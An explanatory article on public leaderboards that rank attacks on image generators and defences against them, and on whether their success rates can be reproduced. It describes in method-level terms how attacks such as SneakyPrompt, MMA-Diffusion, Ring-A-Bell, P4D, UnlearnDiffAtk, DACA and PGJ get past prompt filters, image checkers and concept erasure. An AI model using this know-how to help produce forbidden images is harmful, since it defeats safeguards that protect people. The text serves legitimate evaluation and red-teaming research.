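# Public leaderboards of attacks on image generation models, and whether their results can be reproduced

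## How image generators are defended, attacked and ranked

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, and online services such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the internet, so the models can produce pornography, gore and copies of protected artistic styles. Developers add safeguards to prevent this. Researchers attack the safeguards to test them, and some publish the results as leaderboards, which are public tables that rank defences, attacks or human testers. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts for which an attack counts as successful.

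Such a ranking is useful to others only if they would get roughly the same numbers from the same test. But the outcome of an attack depends on the prompt, the exact model version, the filters around the model, the random noise from which the picture starts, the number of tries, and the judge. The judge is the classifier, language model or person that decides whether the picture is harmful.

### From prompt to picture

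Most of the image generators in this research are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the three parts of Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and decodes latents back into images. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. This encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching captions and images similar embeddings. The third part is the denoising network. During training, developers add random noise to the latents of real images, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the caption.

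To make a new picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program subtracts some of it, and these steps repeat until the decoder can turn the result into an image. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. The same prompt gives a different picture with a different seed, so a prompt that produced a forbidden image once may produce a harmless one the next time.

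At every step the program also strengthens the influence of the prompt, a technique known as guidance. The network makes one prediction without the prompt, p₀, and one with it, p₁, and the program uses

guided prediction = p₀ + α (p₁ − p₀)

where α is greater than 1, which pushes the picture further towards the text than the network's own prediction would. Autoregressive image models work differently: Emu3, one of the systems that Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) cover in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, converts images into discrete tokens and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts text.

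### Where a safeguard can sit

A safeguard can act on the prompt, the model itself or the finished image. *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for attacks on diffusion models, classifies filters on prompts and images as external safeguards and changes to the model as internal ones.

A prompt checker screens requests before an image is generated. The simplest kind blocks any request that contains a word from a list. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, distinguish this keyword matching from semantic matching, which also catches words close in meaning to a listed one. Some services have a large language model assess the request. Deng and Chen (2023), in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, say that DALL·E 3 and Midjourney V6 both did this, and that such a checker rejects gibberish as well as harmful text, which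 blocks the many attacks that rely on invented words. Prompt checkers are popular partly because blocking a request saves the computation needed to generate an image.

An image checker examines the picture after generation. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker computes the image's CLIP embedding and compares it with stored embeddings of 17 sensitive concepts, as Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) explain in *SneakyPrompt*. If any similarity exceeds a threshold, the user gets a black square.

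Anyone who runs an open model can switch off its filters. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, give this as a reason to change the model instead, so that it no longer depicts the unwanted concept, which researchers call concept erasure or unlearning. Kim and Qi sort the methods into three families. Fine-tuning retrains part of the model until its noise prediction for the erased concept ("Van Gogh", say) matches its prediction for a neutral one ("artist"). Closed-form editing achieves a similar result by calculating the new weights directly, without repeated rounds of training. Inference-time intervention leaves the weights alone and alters the guidance or the prompt's embedding while the model runs, so a user of an open model could remove it about as easily as a filter.

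Erasing a concept from a model can also damage images that the erasure was meant to leave alone. For example, removing Van Gogh's style may distort images in the styles of similar painters. A model that produced only blank images would resist every attack but be useless. Tests of defences therefore report image quality as well as attack success, usually measuring quality on harmless captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs.

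Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the statistical distance between a set of generated images and a reference set, and lower is better. When Yang, Hui and colleagues used real sensitive images as the reference set, unfiltered sensitive output from Stable Diffusion scored 113 and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299.

CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt by comparing their CLIP embeddings. Higher is better, and a drop after erasure means the model follows ordinary prompts less closely.

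These measures can distinguish between defences that have similar attack results. *TEA* (2026) presents an erasure method that modifies only the text encoder. It finds that two rival methods erase about as well as its own but have worse FID and CLIP scores on COCO.

### Red teaming and the main attacks

Red teaming is a term from computer security for actively searching a system for weaknesses so that its owners can repair them. For text-to-image models, it mostly means searching for adversarial prompts, which make the model produce images its safeguards should prevent. Yang, Hui and colleagues define an adversarial prompt as one that gets past the filter and produces an image showing much the same thing as a blocked request would have. An erased model may have no filter, and an attack on it succeeds if the erased concept comes back.

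The argument for automating this is that ordinary prompts reveal little. In *Prompting4Debugging*, Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used a program to modify prompts that several safeguards had handled correctly. It turned around half of them into prompts that got through. The team concluded that testing on a limited list of prompts can produce "a false sense of safety".

Attacks differ in the access they need. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which change to each part of the prompt would bring the output closer to the goal. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit prompts and see the outputs. Liu and colleagues add a gray-box category for attackers who have part of the system, typically the text encoder. This is common because many image generators use a freely available CLIP encoder.

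Prompting4Debugging (P4D), an attack by Chin and colleagues, is white-box. It runs two models side by side, one with the safeguard and one without. The undefended model receives the original harmful prompt, and the program adjusts the tokens (words or word fragments) of a second prompt until the defended model makes nearly the same noise prediction. UnlearnDiffAtk, by Zhang and colleagues, uses only the defended model. It adds noise to an existing image of the erased concept, then searches for three to five tokens that, when placed before the prompt, make the model predict that noise as accurately as possible. The reasoning is that a model has not lost the concept if it can still denoise a picture of it when given the right words. Using only one model also means the attack requires less computation.

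Two further attacks work mainly through the text encoder. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients to find a string of tokens that contains no word from a list of sensitive terms but whose embedding is close to that of a forbidden prompt. The researchers computed their prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then reused them on other models and on online services. A separate part of the method makes small changes to an input image, for use against image-editing models followed by an image checker. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) starts from pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept at issue, such as "violence" or "nudity". It averages the differences between their embeddings to get a direction for that concept and adds this direction to the embedding of a prompt. It then uses a genetic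 algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, to find tokens whose embedding matches the sum.

The remaining attacks need no access to the target's internals. SneakyPrompt replaces blocked words with other strings and tests the result on the target. It chooses replacements by reinforcement learning, which rewards prompts that pass the filter and produce an image matching the original request. The search took about 15 queries on average against six filters on Stable Diffusion, and about 24 against DALL·E 2. Deng and Chen's attack, DACA, uses a language model to split a forbidden scene into parts (characters, clothing, actions, objects, background) and describe each in neutral terms. With GPT-4 doing the rewriting, 28 adversarial prompts cost one dollar. PGJ, from Huang and colleagues, uses a language model to find harmless phrases for things that look similar to the forbidden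 one, and makes no queries to the target while preparing the prompt.

| Attack | First posted | Access needed | What it searches over |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 2023 | Queries to the target, plus a local text encoder | Replacements for blocked words |
| MMA-Diffusion | 2023 | Text encoder of an open model; for image editing, the model and its image checker | All tokens of the prompt; small changes to an input image |
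| Ring-A-Bell | 2023 | A general text encoder | Token strings that carry the concept |
| P4D | 2023 | Weights of the defended model and of an undefended one | Tokens of a new prompt, or tokens inserted into the old one |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 2023 | Weights of the defended model | Three to five tokens before the prompt |
| DACA | 2023 | None beyond submitting prompts | Neutral descriptions of parts of a scene |
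| PGJ | 2024 | None beyond submitting prompts | Harmless phrases for things that look alike |

Researchers label the two encoder attacks differently. Liu and colleagues class Ring-A-Bell and the text half of MMA-Diffusion as gray-box. *JailbreakDiffBench* classes both as white-box because they need an encoder's weights, while Hsu and colleagues regard Ring-A-Bell as black-box because it never accesses the model under test. *TEA* lists results for each attack in its black-box tests and again in its white-box tests. The difference matters when a defence has changed the text encoder. An attacker with the changed encoder knows more than one with only the public original, and readers cannot tell from the column heading "white-box" alone which attacker the defence faced.

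Attacks also differ in whether the attacker prepares the prompts in advance. A fixed attack set is a list of adversarial prompts that researchers compute once and then run against every defence. Ring-A-Bell suits this approach, and Kim and Qi list its prompts and those of MMA-Diffusion among the standard test sets for erased models. Fixed sets take little computing time and test every defence on identical prompts, but a defence may do well only because nobody designed the prompts to defeat it. An adaptive attack computes new prompts for each defence, as UnlearnDiffAtk does for each erased model. This takes more computing time but gives a better idea of the worst case.

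Yang, Hui and colleagues tested SneakyPrompt both with newly searched prompts and with stored ones. Against Stable Diffusion's built-in image checker, the new prompts worked 100% of the time. The stored ones worked 69% of the time, because each new seed produced a different image for the checker to classify. The stored prompts always worked against two prompt checkers, because changing the seed doesn't change the text. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026) still reports one-time and re-used prompts in separate columns.

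### The usual prompt sets

Nearly every attack starts from a list of plain requests, and two lists recur. I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) contains 4,703 prompts written by real users, on themes including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and illegal activity. It was released with Safe Latent Diffusion, an inference-time defence, and *JailbreakDiffBench* filters and relabels it before use. Yang, Hui and colleagues created NSFW-200 ("not safe for work") because they found no earlier work that tested safety filters systematically. They had ChatGPT write its 200 prompts, following a post on Reddit.

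Both sets remain in use in 2026, but papers that report testing on I2P rarely use all of it. Hsu and colleagues selected 95 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests on 647 I2P prompts, balances them with 647 harmless COCO captions, and then uses P4D, MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell to produce adversarial versions. Two success rates reported on I2P may therefore come from sets with few prompts in common.

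Other researchers wrote their own lists of prompts. Huang and colleagues objected that the existing sets were small, uneven across types of harm and full of duplicates, so they had GPT-4 generate 1,000 prompts, 200 for each of five types of harm. Deng and Chen compiled 100 prompts, known as VBCDE, and first checked that the services they meant to attack rejected every one. That check matters more than the size of the list, because an attack has not defeated a filter if the filter would have allowed the original prompt anyway.

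### What a leaderboard can rank

Researchers can rank defences, attacks or human testers. To rank defences, they run the same attacks against a series of protected models, as Zhang and colleagues do in their benchmark of erased models, and place the model with the lowest attack success rate first. To rank attacks, they keep the targets fixed and compare adversarial prompts or the programs that write them. *JailbreakDiffBench* hosts a leaderboard of this kind, which accepts sets of prompts from anyone. To rank testers, they give each person the same models and rules and count the successful attacks each one finds.

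## What counts as a successful attack

Rankings of attacks, defences and testers all rest on a count of successes. In the simplest test, the attacker has one try at each of N prompts, and each try produces at most one image. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

where sᵢ is 1 if the attack on prompt i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Thirty successes on 120 prompts give an ASR of 25%. (Allowing several tries per prompt raises the figure even if the attack stays the same.) Two papers can use this formula and still measure different things, because they may disagree about what makes a run a success and which runs belong in N.

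### The conditions of success

*JailbreakDiffBench* defines success as a conjunction. The adversarial prompt must pass the prompt checker, the image must pass the image checker, the judge must find the image harmful, and the image must match the original forbidden request. If each condition is 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, then

s = (prompt passes) × (image passes) × (harmful) × (matches the request)

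and one failed condition makes the whole run a failure. Suppose the forbidden request describes a bloody knife fight. A picture of two cooks chopping vegetables fails because it is harmless. A pornographic picture fails too, because it is not what the attacker asked for.

The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that get through the filters, whatever the picture shows. The attack success rate (ASR) also requires the picture to be harmful and to match the original request. The two rates can differ widely. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, *JailbreakDiffBench* reports a bypass rate of 51.75% for PGJ but an ASR of only 5.75%, while SneakyPrompt scored 7% on both, so PGJ ranks above SneakyPrompt on bypass rate but below it on ASR. An attack can get past almost any filter by rewriting a forbidden request until it is harmless. Definitions of the bypass rate also vary. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which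 presents an attack on filtered image generators, counts prompts that pass the prompt filter and produce an image, and its test systems have no image checker.

Many papers calculate attack success rate (ASR) without requiring the picture to match the request. *JailbreakDiffBench* includes this requirement in its definition of a successful attack but omits it from its ASR formula, and reports alignment with the request in a separate column. *Mind the Gap* does much the same. Any harmful picture then counts as a success, including one the attacker did not want. This is reasonable for a company that wants no pornography on its service, but it is a poor basis for claiming that an attack gives people the pictures they request.

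A match with the request does not always show that an image is harmful, either. *JANUS* (2026), which presents another attack on image generators, gives the example of a request for a nude person. A picture of a clothed person may still get a high CLIP score because most of the content is the same. In some tests, though, a match does establish harm. *PC²* (2026) describes an attack that produces politically controversial pictures of public figures. A run succeeds if the system generates an image, the image keeps the politically sensitive content of the request, and annotators recognise the person. There is no separate harm condition, presumably because showing that person in that scene is the harm.

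Tests of erased models usually involve no filters, so an ASR of 30% there is a different achievement from 30% on a filtered service.

### Before and after the attack

An erased model may produce the forbidden concept without any attack at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate the pre-attack success rate, which they measure with the original prompts, from the post-attack success rate, which covers the additional successes that adversarial tokens bring. In their paper the total is the sum:

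ASR = pre-ASR + post-ASR

They also checked that the model could produce the unwanted images before erasure. Otherwise a failed attack would reveal nothing about the defence.

On their public leaderboard, *UnlearnDiffAtk*, the same terms have different meanings. For nudity, the "Post-ASR" for the erasure method ESD is 76.05%, which the paper gives as the total. This figure already includes the prompts that worked without an attack, so anyone who adds the two columns counts those prompts twice. The table below converts the leaderboard's percentages for three erasure methods into numbers of prompts, out of 142.

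| Erasure method | Successes without attack | Successes in total | Added by the attack | Added, as a share of prompts that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not (FMN) | 125 (88%) | 139 (98%) | 14 | 82% |
| ESD | 29 (20%) | 108 (76%) | 79 | 70% |
| AdvUnlearn | 11 (8%) | 30 (21%) | 19 | 15% |

The paper's narrower post-ASR would be a bad basis for ranking defences. FMN erased so little that the attack had almost nothing left to add, so its 14 added successes make it look more robust than AdvUnlearn, which had 19. The total better measures how often the concept appears, and the last column better measures how much resistance the attack overcame.

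### Which runs belong in the denominator

Some runs end without a picture. The service may refuse, time out or return an error, and researchers have to decide whether such a run is a failed attack or no test at all. Consider an invented experiment with 100 prompts and one try each:

- 10 runs end in a server error.
- 40 are blocked, 30 by the prompt checker and 10 by the image checker.
- 50 deliver an image. The judge finds 36 of these harmful, and 27 of the 36 also match the original request.

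| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and matching, out of all runs | 27 / 100 | 27% |
| Harmful, out of all runs | 36 / 100 | 36% |
| Harmful, out of runs without an error | 36 / 90 | 40% |
| Harmful, out of images delivered | 36 / 50 | 72% |

Each rule has a sensible use. The 27% is the attacker's chance of getting the requested picture, and the 36% is how often the service, as it ran, released something harmful. Removing the errors gives 40%, a fairer estimate of the safeguards, because a server error is not evidence that they recognised a harmful request. The 72% is the chance that an image returned in this test is harmful. The bypass rate in the same experiment is 50%.

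A model can rank worst when success is counted per returned image and best when it is counted per request. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) sent each of eight image generators 1,050 direct requests, without adversarial rewording, for hateful scenes in which animals or a toy character replaced the people. Human annotators labelled every image. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned an image for 66.6% of the requests, and all of those images were hateful. Its per-image rate of 100% ties with ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 as the highest of the eight, but its per-request rate of 66.6% is the lowest by 27 percentage points. The per-image rate also hides a difference between languages. It was 100% in both Chinese and English, although GPT Image 2 produced hateful images for 77.3% of the Chinese requests and 55.8% of the English ones.

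Chu and colleagues do not treat every missing image as a refusal, and a study of language models supports their caution. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested language models as hackers, and its software logged 91 refusals by Anthropic's Claude. All 91 turned out to be messages that the server was overloaded.

Errors can also make a defence look better than it is. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out that if the only verdicts are success and failure, a defence that causes the server to reject requests gets credit for stopping attacks. It proposes adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", and reporting the share of such runs beside the ASR. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which turns published attacks on language models into reusable tests, likewise does not treat a connection error alone as a definite failure of the attack.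 Refusals are different because the safeguard is meant to produce them. *PC²* keeps them in the denominator as failures, and so does *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) in one of its two tests of security agents.

If a paper reports how many runs were inconclusive, readers can work out the lowest and highest possible rates of harmful images. In the invented experiment, between 36% and 46% of the 100 prompts would have produced harmful images, depending on the results of the ten lost runs.

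Published tables do not always make clear how many prompts a success rate covers. For Van Gogh's style, Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts, so every rate should be a multiple of 2%. Yet *UnlearnDiffAtk* lists post-attack rates of 87.8%, 70.73% and 58.53% for the erasure methods SAFREE, RECE and MACE. Those figures match 36, 29 and 24 successes out of 41, which suggests that nine prompts were left out. If so, MACE's rate on the full set could be anywhere from 48% to 66%, and therefore higher or lower than FMN's 56%.

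*JailbreakDiffBench* also reports an alignment value that does not seem to fit its formula. The formula divides by all 400 prompts, but the value for MMA-Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 58.42%, which is not a whole number of prompts out of 400. It equals 111 out of 190, and 190 is ten images for each of the 19 prompts that passed the filters. Readers therefore cannot combine the alignment column with the ASR to find how many harmful images also matched the request.

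### When two success rates are comparable

Even with clear definitions and denominators, a higher number does not necessarily mean a better attack or a weaker defence. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026, NeurIPS 2025) sets out what else a comparison needs. Its examples all concern language models, but the argument does not depend on the output being text.

A success rate describes past runs of an attack. If attack T scores 65% and attack C scores 40%, the judge counted a larger share of T's attempts as successes in that particular test.

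Researchers usually want to claim more than an observed success rate, for instance that T is the better attack. That claim is about the probability that an attack succeeds on a certain kind of request under certain conditions. The observed rate only estimates this probability. To define it, researchers must specify which outputs count as undesirable, what population the requests come from, and what the attacker knows and can do.

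The success rates of two attacks can be compared only if success is defined the same way for both. Chouldechova and colleagues find that this was not the case in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and others, which reported 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for a rival called GCG. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG had only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Comparisons between types of harm have a related weakness, because a model may score worse on "adult content" than on "hate" only because the adult prompts were easier to satisfy.

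The last premise is that each rate accurately measures its own probability. This can fail if some prompts aren't actually harmful. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" questions for language models had success rates of 31% to 52% without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten questions on political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not in two. Image tests have the same problem. Annotators for *JailbreakDiffBench* reclassified 36.3% of the I2P prompts as safe or irrelevant. In image tests, such prompts probably lower the success rate, because a faithful picture of a harmless prompt contains nothing for the judge to flag.

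Measurement can also fail because of the judge. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is

expected ASR = t α + f (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case of two systems with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the expected ASR is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%. The judge makes equally many mistakes on both systems, but it undercounts successes on the first and overcounts them on the second.

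They conclude that two success rates are meaningfully comparable when the underlying probabilities are comparable and both measurements are valid. They call the first condition necessary and the two together sufficient. In practice, the second is often hard to check because nobody has written down what the judge is meant to detect. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Twenty-three gave no definition of harm, and only five developed their own.

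### Does a fixed protocol rescue the ranking?

A leaderboard may not need true rates. It can put every entry through one protocol, with the same prompts, number of tries and judge, and claim only that the order is right. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still ranks people correctly by weight. This is the best reply to the measurement argument, and the formula for judge error partly supports it. Rearranged, it reads

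expected ASR = f + (t − f) α

If t and f are the same for every entry, and t is larger than f, then an entry with a higher true success rate always has a higher expected score, so even a poor judge can rank entries correctly. For example, with t at 76% and f at 16%, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to an expected difference of 6, but the same entry still scores higher.

So the reply depends on whether a judge makes the same errors on every entry. Wan and colleagues tested this by giving eight automatic judges the same responses from two language models. One of the attacks alters a model's internal activity so that it stops refusing. All eight judges scored it 58 to 91 points above GCG, so the choice of judge did not affect which of the two ranked higher.

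The comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3 under the GCG attack depended on the judge. A human annotator found nearly equal success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, and six of the judges also put the models within a point of each other. Two other judges favoured opposite models, though both were applied consistently. The classifier from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, but it had missed many of Llama 3's answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, but it had flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs. Of these two gaps, only the moderation tool's was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

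Even a wide gap between attacks' scores can depend on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three language models. One attack translates the request into a language for which the model has had little training data. It came first, at 96.0%, under a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, but last, at 2.7%, under a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the three models, 31 of 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. They contained no refusal and no answer, so the phrase-matching judge was wrong far more often about this attack than about the others.

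These tests of judges all involve text. The *AnimalFarm* results show that an image ranking can change even when judges agree, since GPT Image 2 moves from joint last to first when the denominator changes. A fixed protocol includes a fixed counting rule, and the resulting ranking measures only what that rule counts.

The larger the gap between two models' scores, the more the judge's accuracy would have to differ between them to explain it. On *UnlearnDiffAtk*, ESD and AdvUnlearn are 55 points apart for nudity. If their true rates were equal, judge error could produce that gap only if the judge's true positive rate or false positive rate differed by at least 55 points between the two models, which would be a remarkable failure for a nudity detector. ESD and another erasure method, UCE, are only 3.5 points apart, or five prompts out of 142. Judge error could produce that gap if both rates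 were four points higher for one model than for the other.

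## How the leaderboards are built

The best-known forerunner of these leaderboards is RobustBench, which Francesco Croce and colleagues launched in 2020 to rank image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. An attacker can make a classifier call a cat a truck by changing the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers had proposed many defences but had mostly tested their own. Earlier in 2020, Croce and Matthias Hein had released AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that runs without tuning, and tested it on more than 50 published models. All but one did worse than its developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. RobustBench made AutoAttack the standard test for every entry and fixed how large a change the attacker could make. It excluded some defences that AutoAttack cannot test fairly, including those that add randomness, and invited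 outsiders to submit stronger attacks designed for a particular entry.

Zhang and colleagues drew on this kind of worst-case testing when they designed their attack on erased image generators, but much of RobustBench does not carry over. Generated pictures don't come with a right answer, as labelled photographs do, so somebody has to judge them. There is no agreed limit on how far an attacker may change a prompt. RobustBench also excludes classifiers that use randomness, which diffusion models need to make pictures. The people who run leaderboards for image generators have settled these matters in different ways.

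### UnlearnDiffAtk

Intel and the OPTML Group, a research group at Michigan State University, started the *UnlearnDiffAtk* leaderboard in 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It ranks versions of Stable Diffusion that have had a concept erased. The six tasks cover nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects, which are churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench, a kind of fish. The leaderboard covers twelve erasure methods, but not all of them on every task. For example, the nudity table has eleven rows, while the garbage truck table has six.

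Each table has four columns: the success rates before and after the attack, FID and CLIP score. The maintainers calculate FID and CLIP score from pictures generated from 10,000 randomly chosen COCO captions. They do not combine the columns into an overall score. Rows are sorted from the highest post-attack rate to the lowest, so the weakest defence is at the top. EraseDiff is at the bottom of the nudity table with a post-attack rate of 2.11%, but its FID of 233 means it has badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures.

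The attack that produces the ranking is white-box and adaptive, so the maintainers compute new adversarial prompts for every entry. Zhang and colleagues derived it from earlier work showing that a diffusion model can double as a classifier. Take an image x of the erased concept, add noise to it, and let E(c) be the model's average squared error in predicting that noise when it also receives the prompt c. A prompt that describes the image well makes the error small. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, the probability that c is the right description is approximately

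p(c | x) = exp(−E(c)) / Σⱼ exp(−E(cⱼ)) = 1 / Σⱼ exp(E(c) − E(cⱼ))

where the sum runs over all candidate prompts. The attacker wants a prompt c′ with the highest possible probability, and therefore the smallest possible sum. Calculating that sum would require a list of rival prompts and many runs of the model for each. A standard inequality for convex functions avoids this:

exp(E(c′) − E(cⱼ)) ≤ ½ exp(2E(c′)) + ½ exp(−2E(cⱼ))

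The last term doesn't depend on the attacker's prompt, so minimising E(c′) is enough to lower the upper limit. The search therefore needs neither an undefended copy of the model, which P4D requires, nor a separate image classifier.

Zhang and colleagues allow five added tokens for nudity and three for styles and objects, because the nudity prompts tend to be longer. The program samples 50 time steps of the denoising process and runs 40 iterations of gradient descent, converting the result back into real tokens. On one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, an attack took an average of 26 minutes per prompt for harmful concepts, 31 for objects and 39 for Van Gogh's style. At that rate, attacking every prompt in all six tasks would take one card about 200 hours per erasure method. This running time probably helps explain why the leaderboard relies on a single attack, while RobustBench uses four.

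The attacker also has to choose the image x. Zhang and colleagues generated theirs with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model the erased versions are based on. When they used images from version 2.1 instead, the success rate against ESD fell from 76.05% to 73.94% for nudity, rose from 32% to 34% for Van Gogh and stayed at 60% for churches. The nudity difference is three prompts out of 142, so the attack does not seem to depend much on this choice.

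The rule for counting successful style attacks makes a much bigger difference. A classifier trained on 129 painting styles labels the Van Gogh pictures, and Zhang and colleagues reported success rates both for Van Gogh as the top prediction and for Van Gogh among the top three. Attacks on ESD succeeded 32% of the time by the first measure and 76% by the second. The leaderboard's figures match the first measure, which the researchers thought might be too strict. Nudity is checked with NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, and objects with a standard classifier trained on everyday photographs.

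### How entries reach the table

Developers who want their method on UnlearnDiffAtk open an issue on GitHub or email the maintainers, who then run the evaluation. Because the maintainers run the tests, developers cannot report only their best run, but they depend on the maintainers' time and care. The maintainers also list their own method, AdvUnlearn, which they describe on the leaderboard as "our defensive method". Including one's own method is common in academic benchmarks, but it makes it more important that others can check the figures.

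For the original paper, Zhang and colleagues considered only methods with public code and results that they could reproduce. They left UCE out of the nudity test because they could not reproduce its results there, but the nudity table now lists UCE with a post-attack rate of 79.58%.

The maintainers keep the nudity results in a plain data file and edit it directly. In June 2024, DamonDemon added nine lines to this file and removed six without describing the change (*Update assets/nudity.csv*, 2024). Another account merged the edit the same day. Hugging Face's *Yimeng Zhang* profile identifies DamonDemon as the attack paper's first author. The edit history shows when a number changed, but not which run produced it.

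The project seems to have slowed since then. Intel's *UnlearnDiffAtk-Benchmark*, the main copy on Hugging Face, lists three contributors. By January 2025, a second copy, OPTML Group's *UnlearnDiffAtk-Unlearned-DM-Benchmark*, was dormant and had not changed for about six months. The maintainers have added at least one method since mid-2024, SAFREE, which first appeared that October.

### Three rows with missing prompts

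SAFREE, RECE and MACE each seem to lack nine prompts in UnlearnDiffAtk's Van Gogh table, and the same arithmetic points to a larger gap of 24 prompts in the nudity table. Every pre-attack rate in the nudity table matches a whole number of successes out of 142 prompts, as do eight of the eleven post-attack rates. The other three, for SAFREE, RECE and MACE, don't match 142 but do match 118. For RECE's 75.42%, 118 is the only number of prompts up to 142 that works.

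| Method | Listed post-attack rate | Closest count out of 142 | Count out of 118 | Possible rate on all 142 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 85.59% | 122 (85.92%) | 101 (85.59%) | 71% to 88% |
| RECE | 75.42% | 107 (75.35%) | 89 (75.42%) | 63% to 80% |
| MACE | 74.57% | 106 (74.65%) | 88 (74.58%) | 62% to 79% |

(MACE's last digit differs because the maintainers sometimes cut decimals off instead of rounding. They list ESD's 108 out of 142 as 76.05%, although it rounds to 76.06%.)

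The church table shows the same pattern as the Van Gogh results. The post-attack rates for SAFREE (68.3%) and RECE (60.97%) match 28 and 25 successes out of 41, while every other method's rate in that table fits a total of 50. The affected methods' pre-attack rates also fit a total of 50 on both tasks. Each of these rows therefore seems to combine a pre-attack rate from the full list with a post-attack rate from a shorter one, so the difference between them does not measure the attack's effect.

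This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the maintainers don't explain it on the leaderboard. SAFREE, RECE and MACE all appear to have lost the same 24 prompts, which suggests a shared list that somebody had filtered beforehand. The maintainers cannot have skipped the prompts that already worked without an attack, because SAFREE had 37 of those, RECE 19 and MACE 13.

The CLIP scores also suggest that someone evaluated SAFREE, RECE and MACE separately from the other methods. Across the nudity, Van Gogh and church tables, these three score between 0.233 and 0.265, while most other methods score about 0.3. In the nudity table, MACE and FMN have almost the same FID (16.9 and 16.86), but MACE's CLIP score is 0.239 and FMN's is 0.308. MACE's CLIP score is about as low as that of ScissorHands (0.235), whose FID of 128.53 indicates severe damage. Different versions of CLIP give scores on different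 scales, so a change of version would produce this pattern without any loss in the models' ability to follow prompts.

The missing prompts could change the order of the table. If the 118 prompts are a subset of the 142, the rates for MACE, RECE and SAFREE on the full list could lie anywhere within the ranges in the last column above. ESD, at 76.05%, falls within all three ranges, so each of these methods could belong above or below it. AdvUnlearn, at 21.13%, and SPM, at 91.55%, fall outside all three ranges, so their positions would not change. Separately, the Van Gogh table and the paper both give Ablating Concepts (AC) a rate of 77%, but that would be 38.5 successes out of 50.

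### Eval-Unlearn

The newest leaderboard of defences is the *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* from REAL Lab, a group at Imperial College London. The group published it in June 2026 and updated it a day later, according to Hugging Face's *REAL Lab* page. By July it ranked twelve erasure methods, seven that change the model's weights and five that act while the model runs. The leaderboard uses eval-learn, a free software package that applies an erasure method, generates pictures and calculates the scores, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can run the same tests.

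REAL Lab argues that results for erasure methods are hard to compare because researchers have tested the methods with different data, measures and settings, so its project offers a single pipeline. The results table has three attack success rates, four measures of picture quality and concept retention, and a combined score.

None of the three attack columns requires a search against the defended model, as UnlearnDiffAtk does. The I2P column uses prompts from the I2P collection without adversarial changes. Ring-A-Bell's genetic algorithm works from a stored direction for the concept. According to eval-learn's *ASR Ring-A-Bell* page, it breeds 50 candidates over 100 generations by default, and each candidate has 16 tokens. Users can skip the search by supplying their own prompts. However, eval-learn's developers caution that handwritten prompts are usually weaker, so a lower success rate with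 them is "not evidence of better erasure".

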